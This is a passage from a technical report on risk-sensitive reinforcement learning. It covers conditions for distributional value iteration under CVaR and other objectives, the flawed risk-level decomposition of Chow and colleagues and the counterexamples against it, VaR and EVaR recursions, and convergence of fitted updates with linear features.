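The first condition is indifference to mixtures. If one set of distributions scores at least as high as another in every state, it must still do so when the state is chosen at random. CVaR fails this condition. At α = 0.1, a certain −10 has the same CVaR as a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise. Now suppose a coin toss gives the agent either a certain 100 or one of these two options. If that option is the certain −10, the overall CVaR is −10. If it is the gamble, the overall chance of −10 is only 5%, and the overall CVaR is 45.

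The second condition, indifference to the discount, is that multiplying all outcomes by γ must not reverse any ranking. Expected shortfall meets this condition because it is also multiplied by γ. Exponential utility does not, which is why its risk aversion had to change from step to step.

The third condition is Lipschitz continuity. If two distributions are a W₁ distance of w apart, their scores differ by at most Lw, for some constant L. The expected shortfall satisfies this with L = 1.

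Under these conditions value iteration reaches optimal performance, although the greedy update need not be a contraction. The first two conditions ensure that if one set of distributions scores at least as high as another at every state and stock, it still does after both go through the same update for any fixed policy. The score after n rounds is therefore the best an agent could get by choosing n actions freely and then receiving a return drawn from the starting guess.

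That last return is discounted by γⁿ, so replacing it with the return of a real policy changes the score by at most Lγⁿ times the distance between the two returns. As n grows, the scores approach the best achievable score at a rate of γ per round. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove the same rate for the policies that are greedy with respect to these estimates.

The estimated distributions may never converge. At the ramp, no plan returns less than −12. If the threshold is below that, stopping and continuing both have a shortfall of zero, so the estimate can switch between the distributions for these two actions forever. This switching is harmless here because it occurs only between actions whose scores are equal and have already converged. Without the running total, each switch at the ramp changed the CVaR used to make the next choice.

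Zero is also a safe starting guess in this method. Guessing zero further return gives an estimated shortfall of s₊, and Bäuerle and Ott's update converges from that estimate.

### Objectives that fail the conditions

Ávila Pires and colleagues sort common objectives by the conditions they meet. "Yes" in the table means that their guarantee applies.

| What the agent optimises | Episodes of limited length | Endless, discounted problems |
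|---|---|---|
| Mean return | yes | yes |
| Expected shortfall below a threshold | yes | yes |
| Expected distance from a target return | yes | yes |
| Expected squared distance from a target | yes | no |
| Probability of exceeding a target | yes | no |
| Probability of exceeding a target by a fixed margin | only without discounting | no |
| CVaR, scored directly in each state | no | no |

The method succeeds on CVaR despite the last row because the agent minimises the shortfall and chooses the starting stock separately. It would fail if it ranked actions by CVaR at each step. The first two conditions are also necessary. If K violates either one, there is a problem in which an agent that knows the optimal return distributions and acts greedily on them ends up with a suboptimal policy.

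Whether the third condition is necessary remains open, but dropping it can lead to a very poor policy. In an example from the paper, an agent's objective is to maximise the probability that its return is positive. At each step it can collect a reward of 1 and finish, or collect nothing and wait. A discounted reward is still positive after any finite delay, so waiting one more step never lowers the estimated probability of success, which stays at 1. If the agent breaks ties in favour of waiting, it waits forever and its return is 0. The estimate of 1 is correct for the best policy, but the agent's actual probability of success is 0. Value iteration makes this mistake even when it starts from the optimal distributions.

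In endless problems, the guarantee covers only some measures. Ávila Pires and colleagues proved that a measure that is both Lipschitz and indifferent to mixtures must be an expected utility, meaning the average of some function of the return. If the designer converts such a measure into rewards for each step, an agent can optimise it without learning distributions. For the shortfall, the conversion by Ávila Pires and colleagues gives exactly the immediate reward that Muni and colleagues use.

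When episodes have limited length, the distributional method can also handle some objectives that no such conversion can express. One such objective assigns a score of 1 if the return is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise, which treats every chance of a loss as equally unacceptable.

### Two further recursions

*Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation* (Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz, 2025) works with the joint distribution of the state and the accumulated reward, rather than with one pair of values at a time. At each step, the planner chooses a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities for several actions, to every combination of state and accumulated reward. The current joint distribution and the chosen rule fully determine the next distribution, and only the final distribution is scored.

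In the example with the fragile item, the planner would track two possibilities: the item is intact and the total reward is 0 (95% of cases), or it is broken and the total is −20 (the other 5%). The four deterministic rules for the last crossing give CVaRs of −8.85, −9, −15 and −15.15, and the best plan is the one with −8.85. The planner can calculate CVaR directly, without searching over thresholds, because it considers the consequences of a breakage together with those of an intact item.

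Bäuerle and colleagues proved that, with finitely many states, actions and steps, working backwards finds the optimal value for any score that doesn't drop suddenly when a gradually changing distribution reaches its limit. The optimal action depends on the history only through the current state and the total reward so far. However, the recursion runs over all possible joint distributions of state and total, which form a continuous space even when the original problem is tiny. For problems with no final step, they proved that optimal policies exist if the score is Lipschitz, but gave an example where the optimal policy has to keep changing over time.

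Bäuerle and Vasileiadis use a similar setting to bring the distribution of returns close to a target distribution. They train a neural network by gradient descent and prove that training converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer help. The policy at that point may not be the best one.

Kim and Min (2026), in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, tackle the sparse signal. In the usual formulation, an episode is informative only if its return falls below the threshold, which happens in roughly a share α of episodes. At α = 0.05, about 95% of them produce a shortfall of zero. Kim and Min instead learn two functions for each state, threshold and action:

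- g is the probability that the remaining return is at most s.
- f is the average of the remaining return, counting it as zero whenever it exceeds s.

The expected shortfall is then s·g − f. In the recursion for g, the probability at each step equals its expected value at the next step. The recursion for f also adds the current reward multiplied by the probability that the episode will end in the tail, so every reward can contribute at the step where it occurs.

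They proved that the recursion is exact for a fixed policy and that a policy is optimal if and only if it is greedy with respect to its own f and g. They also proved that switching to the greedy policy never lowers the best CVaR available across starting thresholds. These results apply to episodes of fixed length and assume that no single value of the remaining return has positive probability, which excludes the ramp. They also assume that f and g are known exactly, whereas the learning algorithm has to estimate them from samples.

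One of their examples shows how the optimal policy uses its running total. The agent first receives a random reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and can then take a fixed reward or go on to riskier rewards with a higher average. At α = 0.1, the optimal policy takes the fixed reward if the first reward was −0.2 or less, and otherwise goes on. A second choice works the same way, with a cut-off of 1.1 for the total so far. This policy has a CVaR of 2.50, compared with 1.96 for always going on.

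### Keeping the total after training

All these policies need the running total when the agent acts as well as when it learns, so in use the agent must keep measuring its rewards on the same scale as in training and update its threshold after each one. If the robot at the ramp didn't do this, its threshold would stay at −7 and it would continue on every visit. Its CVaR would then be −10.33 instead of the −9.5 it had correctly calculated. Muni and colleagues note that most policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of learning values, leave out the running total and so may miss the best policy.

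The threshold can also move outside the range of returns that are still possible. If it falls below the worst of them, every action has zero shortfall and the agent has no preference, even between a good outcome and a tolerable one. A designer can add a rule that breaks such ties by average return, which leaves the CVaR unchanged. If the threshold rises above the best possible return, the agent maximises the mean and ignores risk, as the robot with the broken item does when it takes the ramp. Both behaviours are optimal for the CVaR of the whole episode, but they may surprise an operator who expects caution at every moment.

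## Splitting CVaR across states by risk level

A running total can range as widely as the return, so its grid has to suit the rewards of each problem. Another method for finding the policy with the best static CVaR stores a changing risk level with the state instead of a running total. Risk levels always lie between 0 and 1, so the same grid works for every problem. The method's estimates always converge, but sometimes to the wrong answer.

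### Dividing the tail among the next states

Recall that CVaR is the lowest average reachable when no outcome may become more than 1/α times as likely. If an episode first moves to a random state x′, one can change the probabilities in two stages. The first stage multiplies the probability p(x′) of each next state by a factor ξ(x′), and the second changes the probabilities of what happens afterwards. Every outcome after x′ has already become ξ(x′) times as likely, so the second stage can multiply its probability by at most 1/(αξ(x′)). The lowest average within that limit is the CVaR at level αξ(x′). Therefore

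CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of Σ p(x′) ξ(x′) CVaR_{αξ(x′)}(Z | x′),

where each factor lies between 0 and 1/α and the new probabilities p(x′)ξ(x′) add up to 1.

The new level αξ(x′) is the share of episodes passing through x′ that belong to the tail. In the brake-and-latch example, the brake fails in 20% of episodes and α = 0.1. The tail lies entirely within those episodes and makes up half of them, so the level after a brake failure rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The latch then fails in a fifth of these episodes, so the worst half consists of the 20% that are losses and another 30% that are successes, and its average is 0.6. This is the correct static CVaR, whereas nested CVaR gave 0.

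The mathematicians Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler proved this risk-level decomposition, and Hau and colleagues later gave a short proof along the lines above. Applied at every step, it yields a recursion for the CVaR of a fixed policy at every level y:

V(x, y) = min over ξ of Σ p(x′) ξ(x′) [r + γV(x′, yξ(x′))].

The recursion is correct if the policy's actions do not depend on the levels that the minimisation assigns.

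### From evaluating a policy to choosing one

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, used the decomposition to choose actions as well. Their update picks the best action for each pair of state and level:

(TV)(x, y) = max over a of min over ξ of Σ p(x′) ξ(x′) [r + γV(x′, yξ(x′))],

where r and p now depend on a. (Their paper minimises costs, so its maxima and minima are the other way round.) The contraction proof for nested CVaR carries over, so the update is a γ-contraction with one fixed point. This part of the proof is correct.

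The mistake is the claim that the fixed point equals the best static CVaR. One can think of the factors ξ as the moves of an opponent who tries to lower the agent's average. In the original problem, the agent commits to a policy, and the opponent then divides the tail among the states in the most damaging way. In the update, the opponent assigns a level to each next state, and the agent then picks the action that suits that level. The update has therefore replaced

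max over policies of min over ξ

with

min over ξ of max over policies.

Moving second can only help the agent, so the second expression is never smaller than the first. The two are equal only if the problem has a saddle point, meaning a policy and a division of the tail such that neither side gains by changing its own choice. Chow and colleagues swap the order of the two operations in their proof without showing that a saddle point exists.

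### Estimates that no policy can reach

Hau and colleagues' main counterexample has one decision. An episode starts in state A or state B with equal probability, and α = 0.5. State B gives a reward of 10. In state A, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

If the agent takes the sure 0, the worst half of episodes are those that start in A, so the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the 20% of all episodes that end in a loss and another 30% that pay 10, so the CVaR is −14. Choosing at random between the two actions cannot beat the better one, so the highest achievable CVaR is 0.

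Let q be the share of the tail that the opponent places in A. With these probabilities, q is also the risk level in A. The sure 0 gives an average of 10 − 10q. The gamble gives 10 − 60q for q up to 0.4 and 90q − 50 above that. The update takes the higher of these two averages at each q, and the opponent can reduce it to a minimum of 4, at q = 0.6.

No single policy achieves 4. The opponent could lower the average for the sure 0 to 0 by choosing q = 1, but the update would then switch to the gamble, which gives 40. Choosing q = 0.4 would lower the average for the gamble to −14, but the update would then switch to the sure 0, which gives 6.

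In this example, the agent might still act correctly, because both actions have a CVaR of 0 at level 0.6 and a tie-break could favour the sure 0. Hau and colleagues' appendix has a case in which the method always picks the wrong action. State B now pays 200, α is still 0.5, and the agent has three options in A:

- a large gamble that loses 600 with probability 0.25 and pays 600 otherwise
- a sure 0
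- a small gamble that loses 100 or pays 400 with equal probability.

The table shows the average for each action when the opponent places a share q of the tail in A.

| Action in A | q = 0.25 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gamble | 0 | 100 | 300 | 0 |
| Sure 0 | 150 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Small gamble | 125 | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| Highest of the three | 150 | 100 | 300 | |

An action's true CVaR is its lowest average over all q. The method instead finds the lowest value of the bottom row, which is 100. This minimum occurs where the level in A is 0.5, and the large gamble and the sure 0 tie there. The true CVaR is 0 whichever of the two the agent takes. The small gamble would have given 50, but the method never selects it because one of the other two actions has a higher CVaR at every level in A.

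The loss can be arbitrarily large. If the large gamble's stakes rise from 600 to 6,000, the method's estimate stays at 100 and the two actions still tie, but an agent that breaks the tie in favour of the gamble has a true CVaR of −1,350.

A finer grid of risk levels does not fix this error, since these calculations already allow every level between 0 and 1. A coarse grid adds a second error in the same direction. Chow and colleagues fill the gaps between grid levels by drawing straight lines between values of y·V(x, y). For returns, this function is convex, so the lines lie on or above it and can only raise the estimate. They call their estimate "conservative", but they measure costs and state in a theorem that the estimated cost never exceeds the true cost, which makes the estimate optimistic. They also state in that theorem that the error vanishes as the grid becomes finer, which the counterexamples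 disprove.

### Levels that contradict each other

Godbout and Durand, in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the problem to evaluating policies that depend on the risk level. They define the evaluation gap of such a policy as the recursion's estimate minus the policy's true static CVaR, and prove that the gap is never negative. Every set of step-by-step factors multiplies out to a valid reweighting of whole episodes, but some valid reweightings cannot be produced this way. The recursion therefore minimises over a smaller set than the true CVaR does, so its minimum is the same or higher.

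The gap is zero exactly when, for some worst-case reweighting, one can assign a level to every point of every episode so that three conditions hold. First, the levels must start at α and end at the values the reweighting implies. Second, at each step, the levels of the possible next states must average to the current level. Third, at each assigned level, the policy must choose the action the agent took.

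In the appendix example, the method can return a policy that takes the sure 0 at levels up to 0.5 and the large gamble above 0.5. Starting from α = 0.5, the recursion assigns level 0.5 to state A, so the agent takes the sure 0. But every episode through A then returns 0 and every episode through B returns 200, so the true tail contains all the episodes through A. The correct level in A is therefore 1, where the policy takes the large gamble. No assignment satisfies all three conditions, and the gap is 100.

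A policy that ignores the risk level meets the third condition automatically, which is why the recursion evaluates it correctly. Some policies that use the level also have no gap. One takes the small gamble at levels of 0.5 and above and the sure 0 at lower levels. The recursion gives it a value of 50, which is its true CVaR and the best achievable. Value iteration does not select it because the other policy has an estimate of 100. Since every error is an overestimate, a search for the highest estimate favours policies with large errors.

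Godbout and Durand leave open whether every history-dependent policy has an equivalent without a gap. They also note that checking a policy for a gap currently requires the worst-case reweighting of whole episodes, which the recursion was meant to avoid.

### One level, three best actions

Chow and colleagues presented one advantage of their method as finding the optimal policy for every starting risk level in a single run. Godbout and Durand used the same example to prove that sometimes no single policy based on state and risk level is optimal for every starting level. The table shows the best action in A for three starting levels.

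| Starting level α | Best action in A | Its CVaR | Episodes through A in the tail | Level in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Sure 0 | 0 | half of them, all returning 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Small gamble | 50 | those that lose 100 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | Large gamble | 133.3 | those that lose 600 and a third of those that pay 600 | 0.5 |

In all three cases, the agent reaches A with a level of 0.5 but needs a different action each time. A better algorithm could not remove this conflict if it used the same table of states and levels. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each starting level.

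A running total does distinguish the three cases. The best starting thresholds are 0, 200 and 600. The action with the smallest expected shortfall is the sure 0 at a threshold of 0, the small gamble at 200 and the large gamble at 600.

### Why the recursion works for value-at-risk

VaR has a similar decomposition, but with a maximum where CVaR has a minimum. Saying that the VaR at level α is at least z means that the return falls below z with probability at most α. One can divide this allowance for failure among the next states, giving each a level y(x′), as long as the levels average to at most α. The overall VaR is then the lowest of the VaRs in the next states, under the division that makes this lowest value as high as possible:

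VaR_α(Z) = max over y of min over x′ of VaR_{y(x′)}(Z | x′).

The agent now chooses both the actions and the division of the allowance to make the result as high as possible. The order of these two maximisations doesn't affect the answer. The remaining minimum is over next states, and the agent can choose the best action in each one separately. Hau and colleagues proved that the recursion therefore gives the best VaR and a policy that achieves it, for episodes of any fixed length.

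In the appendix example at α = 0.2, the agent can assign a risk level of 0.4 to state A and 0 to state B. The large gamble loses a quarter of the time, so its VaR at level 0.4 is 600, while B always returns 200. The agent achieves an overall VaR of 200 by taking the large gamble, which brings the return below 200 in only 12.5% of episodes.

Xiaocheng Li and colleagues gave an earlier version of this recursion in their 2022 work on quantile Markov decision processes. When a range of numbers all qualify as the α-quantile, they meant to compute the bottom of the range, called the lower quantile. Hau and colleagues showed that the recursion computes the top, or upper quantile, and that computing the lower one requires the levels to average strictly less than α.

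### Why it fails for entropic value-at-risk

Entropic value-at-risk, or EVaR, is more cautious than CVaR. Both are the lowest average over changed probabilities, but CVaR limits the factor that multiplies each outcome's probability, while EVaR limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions to −ln α. In 2022, Xinyi Ni and Lifeng Lai proposed a recursion for EVaR with the same adjusted levels αξ(x′). Hau and colleagues proved that this recursion can overestimate EVaR even for a fixed policy.

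The example has no decisions. The episode starts in one of two equally likely states, which pay 1 and 0, and α = 0.75. Adjusted levels cannot exceed 1, so the recursion can multiply the bad state's probability by at most 1/0.75. This raises it from 1/2 to 2/3 and gives an estimate of 0.33. EVaR's divergence limit allows a probability of about 0.86, so the true EVaR is about 0.14.

The divergence of a whole episode equals the divergence in the choice of next state plus the average divergence afterwards. The opponent should be free to divide the total between these parts. In the example, nothing random happens after the first step, so the opponent should use the whole allowance on that step, but the adjusted levels prevent this. Hau and colleagues derived a correct decomposition that lets the opponent choose the levels freely within the total. It evaluates fixed policies exactly, but choosing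 actions with it still requires the invalid swap, so it can fail as the CVaR method can.

### Methods that inherited the error

Hau and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed because the CVaR recursion does work for evaluation. Ordinary tests can also make the resulting policies look good. Chow and colleagues had an agent cross a grid with 80 obstacles, using 21 risk levels, then ran 400 trials with some of the obstacles shifted at random. The agent trained at α = 0.11 failed in 5 trials, while an agent that minimised average cost failed in over 120. The first agent's successful routes cost only about 4% more. The method can therefore produce a more careful agent, but the comparison could not show whether another policy had a better CVaR or whether the method's own estimate was right.

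According to Hau and colleagues, the flaw affects the following later work:

- Silvestr Stanko and Karel Macek's faster version of the algorithm (2019)
- a method by Margaret Chapman and colleagues for keeping a system within safe limits (2019)
- an extension by Marc Rigter and colleagues to agents that are uncertain about their environment (2021)
- Rui Ding and Eugene Feinberg's analyses of optimal CVaR policies (2022 and 2023)
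- an application to motion planning for automated vehicles by I Ge Jin and colleagues (2019).

They add that Chapman and colleagues had hinted at the problem in 2019 and 2022.

*Risk-Aware Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2023), which Hau and colleagues do not list, makes the same argument. It extends the approach to several agents that learn from their own costs and share estimates with their neighbours. It proves that its update is a contraction, then uses the same exchange of minimum and maximum to equate the fixed point with the optimal CVaR. The agents may therefore agree on an estimate that is too optimistic.

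Hau and colleagues fully corrected the VaR recursion, but corrected the EVaR recursion only for fixed policies. They offered no correction for CVaR that keeps the risk level as the extra state. In 2025, Godbout and Durand still left an exact algorithm of this kind to future research, even for a single starting risk level.

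## Function approximation

A table needs a separate entry for every state, which is impossible when the states are camera images or joint angles. Function approximation computes all the estimates from a smaller set of shared parameters. In the simplest version, each state has a list of numbers called features, such as a robot's distance from the dock and its battery charge. The state's estimated value is a weighted sum of these features. The agent learns only the weights, so learning in one state also changes its estimates for others.

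After an exact Bellman update, the new values usually can't be written as a weighted sum of the features. The agent therefore replaces them with the closest values that can, normally by least squares. This projection can prevent convergence, even though the exact update guarantees it. A simple method avoids this problem for average reward, but it does not always work for nested CVaR.

### How a least-squares fit can enlarge an error

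Suppose a problem has two states and one feature, which equals 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. A weight w then gives the value estimates w and 2w. All rewards are zero and both states lead to state 2, so the true values are zero, and w = 0 represents them exactly.

From any other w, the exact update gives both states the value 2γw. No weight fits two equal values unless they are zero, so the fit has to compromise. If it counts both states equally, the new weight is

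(1 × 2γw + 2 × 2γw) / (1² + 2²) = 1.2γw.

At γ = 0.9, the weight w grows by 8% every round and the estimates diverge. The exact update shrinks the largest error from 2w to 2γw, but the fit then raises it to 2.4γw.

An agent that follows its policy in this problem spends almost all its time in state 2. If the fit counts each state in proportion to how often the policy visits it in the long run, only state 2 matters. Each update then multiplies the weight w by γ, so the estimates converge.

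Value estimates converge with any linear features when the agent learns the mean return of the policy that generates its data, which is called on-policy learning. The proof defines the distance between two estimates as their root-mean-square difference, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. A least-squares fit with the same weighting cannot increase this distance. Averaging over next states cannot increase it either, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and in the long run the next state has the same distribution as the current one. Discounting then multiplies the distance by γ.

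Peng, Jin and colleagues (2025) restate this result in *Finite Sample Analysis of Distributional TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, along with a bound on the error. The fixed point's error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the error of the best possible fit, or about 2.3 times at γ = 0.9 and 7.1 times at γ = 0.99.

### A bound for nested risk

When values are stored in a table, the nested update is a γ-contraction in the largest error. Ruszczyński and Yang studied updates for a fixed policy, each followed by a fit that weights states by how often the policy visits them. Their bound depends on κ, the largest relative change that the risk measure can make to a transition probability. If the measure can treat a probability of 0.1 as 0.3, for example, κ is at least 2.

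As with CVaR, the score of any coherent measure is the lowest average over a set of changed probabilities. For two guesses U and V, the scores at a state therefore differ by at most the average of |U − V| under some probabilities from that set. The square of this average is at most the average of (U − V)² under the same probabilities. None of them exceeds 1 + κ times the original, so this is at most 1 + κ times the ordinary average of (U − V)² over next states. The rest of the on-policy proof carries over, and the fitted update changes distances by a factor of at most

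γ√(1 + κ).

If this quantity is below 1, repeated updates converge to a single answer. A version that learns from samples also converges with probability 1 under the same condition, provided the features are linear and the agent has unbiased estimates of the one-step risk.

CVaR can make an outcome up to 1/α times as likely, so κ can reach 1/α − 1 when α is at most 1/2. The guarantee then requires the discount factor γ to be below √α, which is 0.316 at α = 0.1 and 0.224 at α = 0.05. Most applications use a discount factor of 0.9 or more.

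Milder risk measures allow larger discount factors. Ruszczyński and Yang's mini-batch method can draw two next states and give weight c to the worse one and 1 − c to their average, which makes κ at most c. At γ = 0.99, the condition γ√(1 + c) < 1 limits c to about 0.02. Using that c for the outcomes of a ramp crossing would lower the ramp's score from 1.3 to 1.287, still well above the corridor's 1. The robot would switch to the corridor only if c were about 0.45, and the condition would then require γ to be below 0.83.

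The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For instance, if every state has its own feature, the fit changes nothing and the update converges for every γ below 1.

### An example that diverges

An example constructed for this report shows that on-policy data do not always prevent divergence. As before, the two states have features 1 and 2, and all rewards are zero. From state 1, the agent now moves to state 2 with probability 0.05 and otherwise stays put. From state 2, it always returns to state 1. In the long run, the agent spends 20 of every 21 steps in state 1. Let α = 0.05.

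If w is negative, state 2 looks worse than state 1. The worst 5% of transitions from state 1 are then exactly the moves to state 2, so the nested update gives state 1 the value 2γw. State 2 gets γw. The fit produces the new weight

(20 × 1 × 2γw + 1 × 2 × γw) / (20 × 1² + 1 × 2²) = 1.75γw.

An agent that learns the mean gives state 1 the value 1.05γw, and its new weight is 0.958γw. The table shows the weight at γ = 0.9.

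| Round | Mean, starting at −1 | Nested CVaR, starting at −1 | Nested CVaR, starting at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.86 | −1.58 | 0.83 |
| 5 | −0.48 | −9.69 | 0.38 |
| 10 | −0.23 | −93.9 | 0.15 |
| 20 | −0.05 | −8,823 | 0.02 |

If the weight starts positive, the nested estimates converge, because staying in state 1 then looks worst and CVaR ignores the moves to state 2. If it starts even slightly negative, it grows in magnitude without limit. The agent then becomes more and more pessimistic, even though nothing bad can happen in this problem and its features can represent the correct answer exactly.

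The estimates diverge whenever γ is above 1/1.75, or 0.571. Ruszczyński and Yang's condition guarantees convergence only below 0.224. Between these two values, the estimates converge even though the condition does not guarantee it.

The cause is the same as in the earlier example, where the states appeared in the data in different proportions than they would under the policy. With a negative weight, the nested update is the ordinary mean update for a different process, in which state 1 always moves to state 2. An agent in that process would visit the two states equally often. If the fit counted them equally, the new weight would be 0.8γw and the estimates would converge. But the data come from the real process, so the fit counts state 2 only a twentieth as much as state 1. CVaR thus turns on-policy data into off-policy data, which is collected under a different policy from the one the agent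 is evaluating.

### The same difficulty in robust decision processes

In a robust decision process, the agent does not know the transition probabilities exactly and plans for the worst ones in a given set. Nested CVaR is a special case in which the set contains all probabilities that are at most 1/α times the original ones. Results for robust processes therefore apply to it.

Tamar, Xu and Mannor proved in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning* (2013) that the fitted robust update converges if, for some β below 1, γ times every probability in the uncertainty set is at most β times the corresponding probability in the data. For CVaR, this condition requires γ < α, so γ must be below 0.1 when α = 0.1. Their proof bounds the changed probabilities before squaring the differences, whereas Ruszczyński and Yang square first and so need only γ < √α. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk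 Measures* (2015) uses the 2013 result to learn nested risk values with linear features, so the stricter condition applies there too.

Tamar and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is restrictive, especially when γ is close to 1, and say they know of no weaker condition that works for general features. They also give an example where the condition fails at only one state and the estimates can diverge, even though the agent stores that state's value exactly.

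The condition does not apply to transitions that end the process, because the value after them is known to be zero. This helps in problems where the only decision is when to stop, such as when to exercise a financial option. If the condition holds for a policy that never stops, it holds for every other policy, so the agent can collect data without stopping and use it to evaluate any stopping rule.

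Another solution is to fit the estimates with an averager, which computes each fitted value as a weighted average of the target values. Tamar and colleagues point out that averagers cannot increase the largest error. The fitted update is then a γ-contraction for any robust set, and therefore for nested CVaR at any α. The simplest averager divides the states into groups and gives every state in a group the same value. In the diverging example, putting both states in one group would multiply the estimate by γ each round. Grouping lowers accuracy, since states in the same group can have very different risks. The largest error at the fixed point can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the error from averaging the true values, a factor of 100 at γ = 0.99.

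### Frozen targets

Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning*, obtained a guarantee for every γ below 1 without requiring the fitted update to be a contraction. Their robust set contains all transition probabilities whose χ² divergence from the original probabilities is at most δ. This divergence is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities, each divided by the original probability.

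With δ = 1/α − 1, this set includes every change that CVaR allows, so the robust value is never above the nested CVaR and can be much lower. For one ramp crossing at α = 0.1, the robust value is −7.85, compared with −5 for CVaR.

The worst average over the set has a formula similar to the maximum formula for CVaR:

max over s of { s − √(1 + δ) × √E[(s − V(X′))₊²] }.

One observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of the expectation but not of its square root. Mandal and colleagues therefore replace the square root of a number z with the minimum of (z/u + u)/2 over positive u. Once u is fixed, they only need to estimate an ordinary expectation. They keep u above a small floor to keep the updates stable, but this makes the scores slightly too low.

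In each block of updates, the algorithm freezes the current value estimates and fits new ones to targets computed from them. The new estimates are then frozen for the next block. In the proof, each block counts as one exact robust update plus an error. The exact update is a γ-contraction, meaning it multiplies the largest error in the value estimates by at most γ. After many blocks, the errors added by the blocks therefore total at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest error from a single block.

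The errors from limited data shrink as the blocks get longer. If the approximation errors are small enough, the data needed for an accuracy of ε grow roughly as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes about 64 times as much data. The agent also learns to choose actions, and the robust value of its final policy falls short of the best by at most 2/(1 − γ) times the error in its estimates, which is 200 times the error when γ = 0.99.

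However, the bound also includes the error that remains in the fit even with unlimited data. Mandal and colleagues define this error as the largest gap, over all functions the agent can represent, between the exact robust update and the fitted result. They note that it can be positive even when the features can represent the correct answer.

In the diverging example, the χ² set at δ = 19 allows state 1 to move to state 2 with certainty, so the robust update is identical to the nested CVaR update at α = 0.05. Freezing the targets does not help, because fitting to frozen targets multiplied the weight by 1.75γ. The algorithm also clips its estimates to the range of possible returns, which is −10 to 10 at γ = 0.9 with rewards between −1 and 1. With exact fits and a negative starting weight, the estimates therefore settle at about −8.1 for state 1 and −10 for state 2, although the true values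 are zero.

The theorem still holds here because its error term for the fit is about 71, but that exceeds the range of possible errors, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Its guarantee is useful only when the features can represent the result of almost every robust update, not just the final answer.

In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) say that common classes of functions do not meet this strong requirement, and that a small set of features may be unable to represent the robust values even when it can represent the ordinary ones.

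### Multipattern risk models

*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) assumes that each state-action pair has d known features, which are non-negative and add up to 1. The pair's one-step risk is the average of d unknown risk measures, called patterns, weighted by these features. Its immediate cost is also a weighted sum of the features. Under these assumptions, the exact update of any function is a weighted sum of the features too, so fitting it adds no error apart from sampling noise.

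For CVaR, the assumption is stronger than it may appear, because a model in which the probabilities mix in proportion to the features does not generally satisfy it. Suppose that success gives a reward of 1 and failure gives 0, and that one action succeeds with probability 0.6 and another always succeeds. In such a model, an action with features halfway between theirs succeeds with probability 0.8. At α = 0.2, the first two actions have CVaRs of 0 and 1, so the assumption requires the action in between to have a CVaR of 0.5, but its CVaR is 0.

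Ruszczyński and Zhang apply the assumption to mini-batch risk measures, for which the mismatch can be smaller. With batches of two, the corresponding scores are 0.36 and 1, which average 0.68, and the action in between has a score of 0.64.

They consider episodes with a fixed number of steps H and measure regret, the total amount by which the agent's policies fall short of the best policy over K episodes. With high probability, regret is at most of order

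d^(3/2) × H × N^(H−1) × √K,

up to logarithmic factors, where N ≥ 2 is the batch size. The average shortfall per episode thus falls as 1/√K. The factor N^(H−1) is already 512 for batches of two and ten steps, and over 500,000 for twenty steps.

For mini-batch CVaR, one can replace N in the bound with 1/α when 1/α is smaller, which helps only with large batches or mild risk aversion. For mean-semideviation, the base of the exponential is at most 2 for any batch size. Ruszczyński and Zhang note that exponential growth with the number of steps is unavoidable in general, because earlier work proved an exponential lower bound for the entropic measure.

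### Learning distributions with linear features

The difficulty with nested CVaR arises because the update contains the risk measure. To estimate the static CVaR of a fixed policy, an agent can instead learn the return distributions and calculate CVaR afterwards. The update for distributions uses the real transition probabilities, so the on-policy argument applies again.

Peng and colleagues proved this for returns on a grid of K + 1 fixed atoms, where the probability of each atom is a constant plus a weighted sum of the state's features. They measure distance as the root-mean-square Cramér distance over states, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. The update followed by the fit is a √γ-contraction in this distance, so it has a single fixed point.

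They also proved that learning the distributions from samples takes about as much data as learning the means with linear features. The number of samples needed for a W₁ error of ε relative to the fixed point grows as 1/ε². It does not depend on K once K is at least 1/(1 − γ), so making the grid finer beyond that point needs more memory but not more data. Jin, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Distributional Temporal Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, improved the method by reducing the noise in its updates and proved a lower bound that matches its leading term.

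The fixed point itself can still be inaccurate. With rewards between 0 and 1, Peng and colleagues bound its squared W₁ error by the sum of 1/(K(1 − γ)³), which accounts for the grid, and a term for the limits of the features. Even with perfect features, K would have to be 400,000 at γ = 0.9 to guarantee a 5% CVaR to within a tenth of the range of returns. Under the bound for tables, a K of about 1,000 is enough for the same guarantee. Much of the difference comes from converting the Cramér distance to W₁ in the proof, so the actual error may be far smaller.

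The bound also limits only the average error over states. A state that the policy visits once in every thousand steps can have an error about 32 times the root-mean-square error. The states that follow an accident are often this rare, and their returns determine the tail.

Linear features can also produce negative probabilities. Suppose states 1 and 2 have features 1 and 2, and the grid has two atoms, at 0 and 10. If a weight gives the lower atom a probability of 0.8 in state 1, it gives that atom 1.1 in state 2, leaving the upper atom with −0.1. The mean for state 2 is then −1, below any return on the grid. Peng and colleagues extend their distances to such cases, and the total probability remains 1. But "the worst 5% of outcomes" no longer has a clear meaning, so the bound of w/α on the error in CVaR does not apply directly.

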